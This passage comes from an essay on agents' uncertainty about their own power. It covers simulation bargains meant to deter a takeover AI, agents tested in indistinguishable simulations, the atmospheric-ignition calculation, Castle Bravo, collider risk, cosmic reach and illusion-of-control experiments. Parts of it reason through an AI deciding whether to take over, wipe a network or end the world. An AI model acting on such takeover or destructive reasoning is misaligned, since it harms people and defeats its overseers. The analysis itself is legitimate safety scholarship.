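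Making itself unable to understand the threat works only if the simulators give up when they see that the AI has done so. If they switch off every copy that attacks, including those that cannot understand why, the AI with the calculation loses 0.9 if it is a copy and gains 0.09 if it is not. It should then make itself unable to understand the threat only if it is more than 91% confident of being the original, which is the same condition as before. The dispute is therefore about who would back down. Nate Soares, the best-known critic of these schemes, argues that a capable agent would have a policy of not giving in to threats, because giving in attracts more of them. Matolcsi answers that the offer of ten planets is a good trade rather than a threat, so such a policy gives an AI no reason to refuse it. Most AIs would be glad that the simulations exist, and one that refuses the offer still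 gets its server.

A harder objection is that the AI's prior may give simulations very little weight. A simple account of its experiences is that it lives in a universe that began with the Big Bang and produced it through ordinary physics. An account that places it in a simulation needs the same universe, a civilisation within it, and the choice of this particular simulation from all those the civilisation might have run. Under a prior like AIXI's, each extra bit of description halves an account's weight. If specifying the choice takes 40 bits, a single simulation starts with about a trillionth of the weight of the real world.

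Matolcsi argues that the AI does not know which worlds physics produces either. It finds itself with a particular creator on a planet with a particular gravity, and these details may be just as surprising in reality as in a simulation. If half of all civilisations avoid an AI takeover, and each of these runs two simulations of one, then two thirds of all AIs taking over are in simulations. An AI that cannot tell which of its experiences are typical of simulations should therefore assign a two-thirds probability to being in one.

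Both arguments fit into one formula. Let $w$ be the share of civilisations that succeed, $n$ the number of simulations each of them runs, and $k$ the number of bits by which the simulators' choices fit the AI's experiences worse than physics does. If every copy counts equally, the odds of being in a simulation are

$$\frac{w}{1-w}\; n\, 2^{-k} \quad \text{to } 1.$$

With $w$ at one half, $n = 2$ and $k = 0$, the odds are 2 to 1, which is Matolcsi's two thirds. If $k$ is 40, each successful civilisation must run about 110 billion simulations to bring the odds up to 1 to 10, at which ten planets become a fair offer. So the disagreement is about $k$, which depends on how well a future civilisation could reproduce the range of AIs that failed civilisations build. The future civilisation could lower $k$ by letting life evolve on real planets and watching what it built. Nobody has estimated $k$,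 so neither side can yet claim that a good prior supports its view.

In the post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues mainly against people who expect a sophisticated AI to be cooperative by nature. Under some decision theories, an agent should cooperate with others whose choices depend on its own. But Soares points out that such an agent cooperates only when this gets it more of what it wants. It would cheat a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock stays the same whatever the agent does. People who cannot tell whether an AI means to keep its word are in much the same position as the rock, since they would release the AI either way.

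Soares also rejects a deal in which the AI hands over half the universe and people use that half to run simulations and reward the copies. An AI that refuses can fill the whole universe with paperclips. If it accepts, and people spend 1% of the universe on its reward, it gets only 51%. Matolcsi agrees, but replies that in the new proposal the reward comes from worlds where humanity has won, and is larger than what the AI would give up. The simulators also don't need to read the AI's mind, because they can watch what it does before they reward it.

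According to Matolcsi, Soares conceded in the comments that such a scheme might work, but doubted that humanity would have the resources for it. Whether we succeed may already be almost settled by our situation. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, $w$ is about $2^{-75}$, and the winners would have to give up about $4 \times 10^{22}$ planets for every one they saved. Soares thinks they would struggle to get back even one star in exchange for everything they had. Matolcsi replies that the relevant chance of success is that of civilisations roughly like ours, perhaps as they stood 200 years before building AI, rather than our own chance now. This seems right if the AI cannot tell a hopeless civilisation from a promising one, but a superintelligence that has just defeated its makers may be able to judge how close they came to succeeding.

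The plan also depends on the winners keeping their promise. Commenters on Matolcsi's post said that a promise made now can't bind the people who survive, just as a child's vow to spend a fortune on comic books doesn't bind the adult. Matolcsi agrees that the promise can't be binding, but thinks a rich adult would usually honour a child's solemn vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. Another commenter argued that the AI won't know whether people will keep the promise, so it will put the chance at one half. If it also gives humanity a 20% chance of having succeeded, and ignores the number of copies, the probability that it is in a simulation is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or one in nine, which is just enough for the plan to work.

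One commenter raised a version of the brain race: a victorious AI could run simulations of its own young self and, as the likelier winner, could run more of them than humanity could. This should make no difference to an AI that wants paperclips, because a copy in such a simulation neither gains nor loses a planet by sparing anyone. These copies therefore drop out of the comparison between ten planets and one. But an AI that cares about its own survival could promise eternal life to every copy that seizes power, just as Dr. Evil could set his brains to suffer if they surrendered. Matolcsi admits not knowing how to reason about this case, but thinks such an AI would still spare humanity because doing so would take few resources.

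Matolcsi also concedes that an AI might not take simulation arguments seriously, as many shrewd people don't, and that it might kill many people in its hurry to take over before the bargain took effect. The proposal gives some kinds of AI a reason for restraint, provided they believe the simulations are numerous enough and can't find out that they are in the real world, but it is much weaker as a prediction of what an actual AI would do.

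### Knowing everything except where one is

These schemes depend on speculation about the far future, but an AI can be in Dr. Evil's position today. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that developers routinely test AI agents in simulations that the agents cannot tell from real use. An agent could know this, and know nearly everything about the world and how people use agents like itself, without knowing whether it is in a simulation.

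Here the tests and the real use belong to the same world, so Elga's principle applies directly. Suppose a company runs an agent 99 times in a perfect replica of its computer network and once in the real one. By this principle, the agent should think it 1% likely that it is in the real network. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that it might be useful for some doubt of this kind to persist after deployment, and leaves open whether an AI needs it to accept correction from people.

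Now suppose the agent ignores the tests and decides to wipe the network. Even if it knows every machine, every password and the effect of every command, it destroys only a replica in 99 of the runs and the company's records in the other. Its beliefs about networks are equally accurate in every run. Elga observes that the hypothesis that one is a duplicate conflicts only with one's beliefs about one's own place in the world, not with any proposition one believes about the world itself. An agent can therefore be right about all of physics and still have a plan that affects nothing outside the laboratory.

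## Calculating how far a catastrophe could spread

The power company's operators knew what a switch in the real control room would do, but not which room they were in. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had the opposite problem. They had to calculate what the explosion might do to the surrounding air, because finding out by testing could cause irreversible harm.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

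In the summer of 1942, a small group of theoretical physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss atomic weapons. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller, a member of the group, was already interested in fusion, in which light nuclei combine at very high temperatures. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can also react and release energy. Teller asked whether a bomb could start such reactions in the air, and whether their heat could start more, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

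Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, described the episode in a 1991 interview, which Horgan later published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his estimate rested on theory alone. Meanwhile, Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the director of Los Alamos, had gone to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men talked it over at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. Compton later recalled that they had concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe.

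The episode became public in 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account. In it, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. When a radiation physicist revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible.

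The best-known written argument, Los Alamos report LA-602 by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, contains no such probability. It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first atomic explosion, on 16 July 1945. Some accounts wrongly place it six months before the test. Bethe maintained that the answer was already clear before Trinity, but the physicists may not have had the argument in this form when they went ahead.

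For the air to keep burning, each newly heated region must gain more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses. The main loss is radiation. Hot electrons give off X-rays as they pass nuclei, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. Let $G(T)$ be the energy that reactions release each second at temperature $T$, and $L(T)$ the energy that the electrons radiate away. Konopinski and his colleagues called the ratio of the two the safety factor:

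$$S(T) = \frac{L(T)}{G(T)}.$$

As long as it is above 1, the burning dies out.

They could calculate $L$ fairly well, but $G$ depended on the missing measurements. They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. One version of the calculation treated nitrogen nuclei as solid balls that react whenever they touch, and another allowed for the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), about the most it could, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released. They also ignored several effects that would have left less of a bomb's energy to heat the air.

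Even on these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was smallest at extreme heat. The abstract of LA-602, reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, puts the safety factor at about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke write that a real explosion heats the air to a few million degrees. In a fireball big enough to reach the higher temperature, hot electrons would also lose energy to the light around them through Compton scattering, which would widen the margin.

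Konopinski and his colleagues made up for missing data by deliberately overestimating the danger. For the air to ignite, the reactions would have to release more than 1.6 times the energy they assumed, which was already as high as they thought reasonable. If the real reactions release a tenth of the assumed energy, the safety factor is 16 rather than 1.6. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than assumed in LA-602. The margin is much larger for ordinary hydrogen, which some people feared might explode in the oceans. Bethe wrote that the reaction between hydrogen nuclei is at least $10^{17}$ times too slow for an explosion, even at 20 million degrees, in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted long afterward (Bethe, 2020).

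LA-602's conclusion is less confident than Bethe's later remarks suggest. Konopinski and his colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but could not exclude a more complicated kind of burning. They called for further work because their argument was complex and because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. An attempt to burn the whole atmosphere could therefore fail and still have global effects.

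The physicists feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they were right to conclude in LA-602 that this was unlikely. But they left out a reaction through which nuclear tests did change the atmosphere worldwide. Neutrons from the explosions turned nitrogen into radioactive carbon, and Wiescher and Langanke report that by the 1960s its concentration relative to ordinary carbon had doubled.

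### Castle Bravo

The scientists who prepared the Castle Bravo test had to predict the size of an explosion, which is harder than showing that something will not happen. The test yielded 15 megatons. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives 6 megatons as the most the scientists expected, while *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a predicted range of 4 to 8.

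The usual explanation is that the designers underrated their lithium fuel because they thought lithium-7, the more common form of the element, was inert. The timing seems to support this. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, found that the first report of the relevant reaction appeared in a journal dated 1 March 1954, the day of the test. The report covered only one of the ways the reaction can occur, and its estimate was about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's. Physicists should have expected the reaction from what they already knew about lithium-7 by 1954, but nobody had studied it in detail.

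Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, nevertheless call the explanation false. They and their colleagues recalculated the test with modern computer codes and found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with separate codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, but few documents survive to show how the designers accounted for the discrepancy, and the real reason may never be known. Wellerstein had also doubted the story, arguing that the designers were unsure how well lithium-7 would burn and had already planned to test it.

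If Bates and Chadwick are right, the mistake could lie almost anywhere in the forecast. For decades, even people at Los Alamos repeated an explanation that was plausible and fitted the dates, but a calculation has now contradicted it.

The planners misjudged the fallout as well as the yield. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Wellerstein notes that an earlier hydrogen bomb test, Mike, had produced a lot of similar contamination in 1952, yet many planners believed that it had produced very little. They drew the wrong lesson because the wind had carried the fallout over the open sea, and the only monitoring seems to have been on the islands.

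Even after the Bravo test, it was hard to establish how far the fallout had spread. Three organisations reconstructed it and drew areas of quite different shapes, all extending 50 to 100 miles further than the area on the best-known map. The test also had political effects that no calculation of yield could include. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

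### Why one calculation held and the other failed

Both groups lacked measurements they needed, but only Konopinski and his colleagues were calculating a limit. They only had to show that losses exceeded gains, so they could replace each unknown quantity with a value that made ignition more likely. The Bravo forecast was an estimate of what would happen, which could be wrong in either direction. If the planners had wanted a limit, they would have asked how large an explosion the physics allowed and cleared enough of the surrounding sea for one that size.

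The size of the errors supports this explanation. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the forecast 6 megatons. If LA-602 had used best estimates and had underestimated the energy gained by the same factor, its smallest margin of 1.6 would not have been enough. But nobody knows what went wrong with Bravo, and a more cautious method might not have caught it, because overestimating the listed dangers does not account for one missing from the list.

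Two cases would reveal little about how often such calculations fail, even if they were random draws from a large collection. One failure in two is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, by the usual 95% standard. These cases are not random draws. People remember Bravo because the forecast failed, and the ignition calculation because so much depended on it. If the physicists had wrongly concluded that the atmosphere was safe, nobody would have survived to write about it, so the historical record can include people who wrongly feared they could end the world but not people who made the opposite mistake and went ahead.

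### When the argument itself may be wrong

Since history cannot supply the failure rate directly, one needs another way to allow for mistakes. Ord and colleagues begin with a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

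$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A),$$

where $P$ stands for what a reader of the report should believe, rather than for the real chances.

Suppose the reader thinks that the argument has a 0.999 chance of being sound, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is not. The probability of catastrophe is then

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.001 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-6},$$

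or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely reason would be a flaw in the argument, not a one-in-a-billion accident.

The same formula brings down a probability that is close to 1, as Ord and colleagues note. Take an agent whose calculations give its plan a 0.99 chance of ending the world. It thinks the calculations have a 0.7 chance of being sound, and that otherwise the plan has a 0.01 chance of working. It should put the probability of the world ending at

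$$0.99 \times 0.7 + 0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.696,$$

or about 0.70. This matters for what the agent does, because it now has a 30% chance of having to live with the results. Suppose it wants the world to end and values success at 100, but values being left in a damaged world, among people who know what it tried to do, at −300. At 0.99, the plan seems to be worth 99 − 3 = 96. At 0.696, it is worth 69.6 − 91.2, or about −22, so the agent should leave the world alone.

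The two examples differ in which guess matters most. The following table varies only the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Reader of the one-in-a-billion report | Agent with the 0.99 plan |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2 in a billion | 0.693 |
| One in a thousand | 1 in a million | 0.693 |
| One in a hundred | 1 in 100,000 | 0.696 |
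| One in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 0.723 |

The agent's result hardly changes, because it depends mostly on whether the calculations are sound. The reader's result varies by a factor of 50,000.

Retraction and error rates give some evidence of how often arguments are unsound. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they have every reason to be careful. These figures are only a rough guide, because a paper may contain a serious error that nobody notices, or a slip that doesn't affect its conclusion.

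To get a better estimate for a particular argument, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. If $T$, $M$ and $C$ mean that each of these is good enough for the purpose, and errors in calculation are independent of the rest, then

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

If the probabilities are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.99, for example, the argument has a 2% chance of being unsound. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of an error in calculation. One piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because of an error in theory. He calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before physicists knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat inside it. Checking could not have corrected his estimate without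 awareness growth.

Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo as an example of a faulty model and give the lithium-7 explanation. Bates and Chadwick's results suggest that this example contained a hidden flaw, which would support the general point. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be unsound too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that, if so, one should believe the report. The probability of the catastrophe would still be about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

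### The case of the colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, some people feared it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Another fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, so a collision could start a bubble of "true vacuum" that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

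The main reassurance came from cosmic rays. Particles from space have been colliding with the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any machine can produce, and the Moon and the stars are still there. This is a way of learning about an irreversible act without performing it. One analysis used such evidence to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. But it took about 30 steps to get there. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one would be

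$$1 - 0.9999^{30} \approx 0.003,$$

more than a million times the estimated risk.

The argument had a gap. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if such disasters were common, the few remaining observers would see much the same reassuring evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this by considering how planets form over time, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. This supported the original conclusion, which the original argument had not been enough to establish. Whether survival counts as evidence is disputed, since the version of AIXI that Martin and colleagues studied does become more confident each time it survives.

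The later worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied with three arguments, each of which would still hold if the one before it failed. According to several theories, any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, but cosmic rays would also have created charged black holes, which would have stopped inside the Earth and, if they were dangerous, destroyed it long ago. If it neither evaporated nor stayed charged, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or grow so fast that similar black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

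If three arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three fail together only once in a million times. Real arguments are rarely that independent, because they share theories and sometimes the same people check them. Ord and colleagues praise the approach but did not think that it settled the matter. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If the most one would accept is 1,000 expected deaths, then

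$$P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A) \le \frac{1{,}000}{6.5 \times 10^9} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality were unsound, the chance of disaster if this one was unsound would have to be below 0.15%. They claimed only that nobody had given a good reason to think the chance was that low, not that it was higher.

Giddings and Mangano's paper gives no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford. A number that small adds almost nothing to the total in the formula. If one in a billion arguments like this were unsound, and one in a billion of those failures led to disaster, that alone would make the probability of disaster $10^{-18}$, which is $10^{22}$ times as large. Calculating the $10^{-40}$ more exactly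 would not reduce this larger probability, but an independent argument could.

### Probabilities without evidence

One could object that the one in a thousand in Ord and colleagues' first example is made up. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar complaint about arguments concerning the far future. Someone gives an enormous outcome a small but significant probability, offers no new evidence for it, and relies on the outcome's size to reach the conclusion. Anyone can invent such outcomes. For example, everyone in the future might be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols, a possibility Thorstad would put at less than $10^{-100}$. Most claims of this kind must be very improbable, because they exclude one another. Out of a million incompatible futures, at most a hundred can have a probability of 1% or more.

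The objection is strong when applied to the one-in-a-billion report. If the chance of a catastrophe when the argument is unsound is one in a trillion, instead of one in a thousand, the second term shrinks to $10^{-15}$ and the report's figure barely changes. Ord and colleagues have evidence that arguments fail, but very little evidence about how often such a failure would lead to catastrophe.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by comparing the risks of AI to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to get rough and disputed probabilities from experts' judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Leaving the second term out of the formula amounts to setting it to zero, and there is no evidence for that value either.

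This reply shows that one needs some number, but not that one in a thousand is reasonable. A better reason to take a risk seriously is a plausible way for it to happen. Ord and colleagues accept this when they consider whether their argument would forbid people to drop a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Karni and Vierø's agent likewise had reason to fear the unforeseen only where one act was more likely than another to cause it. Thorstad's carols offer no recognisable mechanism to study, whereas physicists could study nitrogen in a fireball and black holes in a collider and so narrow the range of reasonable guesses.

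### How much of the universe anyone can affect

Physics also limits how far an agent's actions can reach, whatever its plan. Nothing travels faster than light, so an act cannot affect a place before light from the act could arrive there. In an expanding universe, some places are so far away that the light will never reach them, because the space in between grows too quickly.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates where this limit lies. He measures distances by where galaxies are now, which removes the effect of later expansion. A signal that leaves the Earth today can eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls this region the *affectable universe*. The observable universe, from which light or other signals could already have reached us, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. If galaxies are spread evenly, the share of it that anyone on Earth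 can still affect is

$$\left(\frac{16.5}{46.4}\right)^3 \approx 0.045.$$

More than 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe are therefore beyond our influence, and the proportion is rising. In about 150 billion years, even the nearest galaxy groups will be unreachable from ours.

The limit holds for the worst collider accident anyone has imagined, a bubble of true vacuum. A bubble that started today would expand at the speed of light, but it would never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. An agent that counts the whole observable universe as its world, and expects such a bubble to destroy it, has a bounded plan. The limit would not protect Earth, and it does not help an agent find out whether it can start a bubble. But an agent can learn this limit on its power without acting or knowing what its action would do.

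These distances also depend on the standard cosmological model, which Ord uses and in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. He notes that the model has strong experimental support but is not settled, and that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the model were wrong, nothing would travel faster than light, but without acceleration a signal might keep reaching new galaxies forever. Suppose an agent gives the model a 0.95 chance of being right, and thinks that if it is wrong, the chance of ever affecting a galaxy 20 billion light years away is one half. Affecting that galaxy is impossible under the model, but the agent should put the probability at 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

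## Experiments on how people judge their own control

The planners of Castle Bravo learned how wrong their forecast was only when the bomb went off. Psychologists can study people's mistakes about their own power more safely with a small task. They decide in advance how much the participants' actions affect the outcome, then ask the participants how much they think their actions matter. The error is the difference between the participants' estimate and the actual effect. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* points out that outside the laboratory, researchers almost never know how much control a person really has.

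### Measuring real control

Suppose a participant has a button and a light, and in each round she either presses the button or leaves it alone. Her control over the light is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{light} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{light} \mid \text{no press}).$$

$\Delta P$ is 1 if the light comes on whenever she presses and never otherwise, and 0 if the button is disconnected. It is negative if pressing tends to keep the light off, which is also a kind of control. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, say that an act controls an outcome when the two probabilities differ. With only two acts, this is the same as the outcome being within the agent's reach, and $\Delta P$ also measures the size of the effect. Replacing $P$ with the participant's own probabilities $Q$ gives the control she believes she has.

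After 40 rounds, her record might look like this.

| | Light came on | Light stayed off |
|---|---|---|
| She pressed | 18 | 6 |
| She did not press | 12 | 4 |

The light came on after 18 of her 24 presses and in 12 of the 16 rounds in which she did nothing. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* sets out the standard formula, which subtracts the second rate from the first, giving 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The presses seem to work only if she ignores the bottom row of the table. Someone who presses every time has no bottom row to look at, so she keeps her belief for the same reason as an agent that never pulls its lever.

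Even a careful participant can see a difference that is due to chance. If the light comes on at random three quarters of the time and she presses in half of the 40 rounds, the light's frequency when she presses will differ from its frequency when she doesn't by 0.15 or more in over a third of such experiments.

Measuring a person's control takes many rounds in which they act and many in which they don't. Nobody could run those rounds with a lever that might end the world, so these experiments can measure the direction and size of people's errors only for minor, repeatable acts. When people can't repeat an act and see what happens, their errors could be larger or in the opposite direction.

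### Lottery tickets

The best-known experiments concern outcomes that people cannot control. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defines its title phrase as expecting to succeed more often than the odds justify. Langer predicted that people would become overconfident in games of chance that had features of games of skill, such as competition or choice.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's most famous test. Office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets with pictures of football players. Langer let 27 of them choose a ticket and assigned tickets to another 26, matching each one to a chooser's ticket. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their tickets asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

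If the price depended only on the perceived chance of winning, the choosers must have thought their chance was more than four times as high as people with assigned tickets thought theirs was. But even people with assigned tickets wanted nearly twice what they had paid, so something else affected the price. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) suggest that choosers may have picked a player they liked, or expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had chosen and it won.

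In another of Langer's experiments, participants could exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Some had learned their ticket's three numbers over several days, and others had learned them all at once. In the first group, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the second. The first group was also more confident of winning, which regret alone does not explain.

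Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect of choice. Clark and Wohl report that Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to do so with coins and dice. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) recounts that Kühberger and colleagues tried four times in 1995 and failed each time.

Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants, publishing their analysis plans before collecting the data. In one, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a number from 1 to 6. Those who chose their number and those who received one at random both bet 21 cents on average. Choosing among identical-looking chocolates also did not make people expect a tastier one.

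Klusowski and colleagues tested whether bets could reveal a sense of control by giving some participants real control. The six numbers had chances of winning from 10% to 60%, and a winning bet paid three times the stake. Participants who could choose their number bet 25 cents, while those assigned one bet 20 cents. When every number had a 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents. Bets therefore responded to control, but only weakly. Choosing the best number raised the expected return on a dollar from an average of $1.05 to $1.80, yet people bet only five cents more. An illusion of control worth two or three percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

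Klusowski and colleagues did find a difference of about that size when they asked people directly for probabilities. A computer had hidden a dollar in one of three identical boxes. People who chose a box gave it a 35.6% chance, on average, of holding the dollar, and people who were assigned a box gave theirs 32.1%.

People who choose their box can report higher chances on average than people who are assigned one, even if choosing changes nobody's beliefs. Suppose a quarter of people believe that the middle box has a 50% chance, and everyone else thinks the boxes are equally likely. If they can choose, the believers take the middle box and report 50%. If the computer assigns boxes, the believers get the middle one only a third of the time and report 33.3% on average. Over the whole group, the average report is then 37.5% among people who choose and 33.3% among people assigned a box.

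The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some participants for their estimates before they had a box. Although they were told that all three boxes were equally likely to win, 33% of these people in one experiment and 26% in the other gave unequal chances. Choosing also did not raise people's confidence in their favourite box. Average confidence was 39.9% before choosing and 38.4% after in the first of the two experiments, and 38.0% and 37.3% in the second.

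Roughly three in ten people were therefore wrong about their power. The prize was outside their reach because no choice of box could change the chance of winning. It was within their believed reach because they thought they knew a better box. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little by itself, and think this is close to Langer's view. People who pick family birthdays for a lottery already believe those numbers are special. Klusowski and colleagues did not test competition, familiarity or active involvement, so the result about tickets whose numbers emerged over several days still stands, though the evidence for it is much weaker than theirs.

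### The button and the light

In the button task, people get evidence about their control in every round, whereas a person with a lottery ticket gets none before the draw. They use this evidence fairly well when the button has an effect. According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, they can tell whether the button makes the outcome more or less likely and roughly by how much, but they tend to report some control even when the button has no effect ($\Delta P = 0$).

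How much control people report over a light depends on how often it comes on. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* describes this "outcome density effect": people who have no control over the light rate their control higher when it comes on 75% of the time than when it rarely comes on. The error can affect later behaviour. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people who had come to feel more control over a light bulb persisted longer at a task as its rewards declined.

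Part of the error may come from the way psychologists record it. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and the right answer is 0, every mistake is an overestimate. Suppose half the participants would answer 10 and the other half −10. The second half have to answer 0 instead, so the average is 5, although the group had no bias. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* finds that such scales exaggerate the effect. In a thesis, Cobbs found that people overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. People who are unsure and give answers nearer the middle would show the same pattern, but Cobbs's participants seemed to base their answers on how often the light came on.

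People exaggerate their own control, and *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* notes that they make the same mistake about a stranger who takes a fake medicine and reports feeling better. Their self-esteem is not at stake in the stranger's case. This suggests that the error comes from how people learn about causes in general, including their own acts, rather than from a need to protect their self-esteem, which is an older explanation.

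In a study published in 1979, the psychologists Alloy and Abramson gave depressed and non-depressed students a button and asked them afterwards how much control they had had over a green light. When the button did nothing, the non-depressed students overestimated their control and the depressed students came closer to the truth. This finding became known as depressive realism, or being "sadder but wiser".

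Later evidence has not supported the idea in its general form. *testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports the results of a 2012 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Moore and Fresco. Depressed people overestimated their control by 0.53 standard deviations, nearly as much as non-depressed people, who overestimated theirs by 0.60.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the button task in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, a preregistered study with 246 online workers and 134 students. The task had three versions, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. In two of them the button did nothing, and the light came on in a quarter of the 40 rounds in one version and three quarters in the other. In the third, participants had some control. The researchers found no evidence that depressed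 people judged their control more accurately. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, possibly because of anxiety. Depression made little difference among the students.

One of the original researchers replied, in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser*, that Dev and colleagues had repeated only the second of the four 1979 experiments, the one with the least robust results. She also said that the effect occurs only under certain conditions, and that depressed people were never more accurate about the world in general. Her narrower claim may be right, since a failure to repeat one experiment does not rule it out. But the meta-analysis suggests that any such advantage is very small or limited to a few situations.

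### Learned helplessness

The opposite mistake is to have control and act as if one had none. In 1967 Seligman and Maier trained eight dogs to stop electric shocks by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in a second group of eight received the same shocks as a partner in the first group, but its panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks. The next day, each of the 24 dogs went into a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The first and third groups learned to do this easily, but six of the eight dogs in the second group never escaped.

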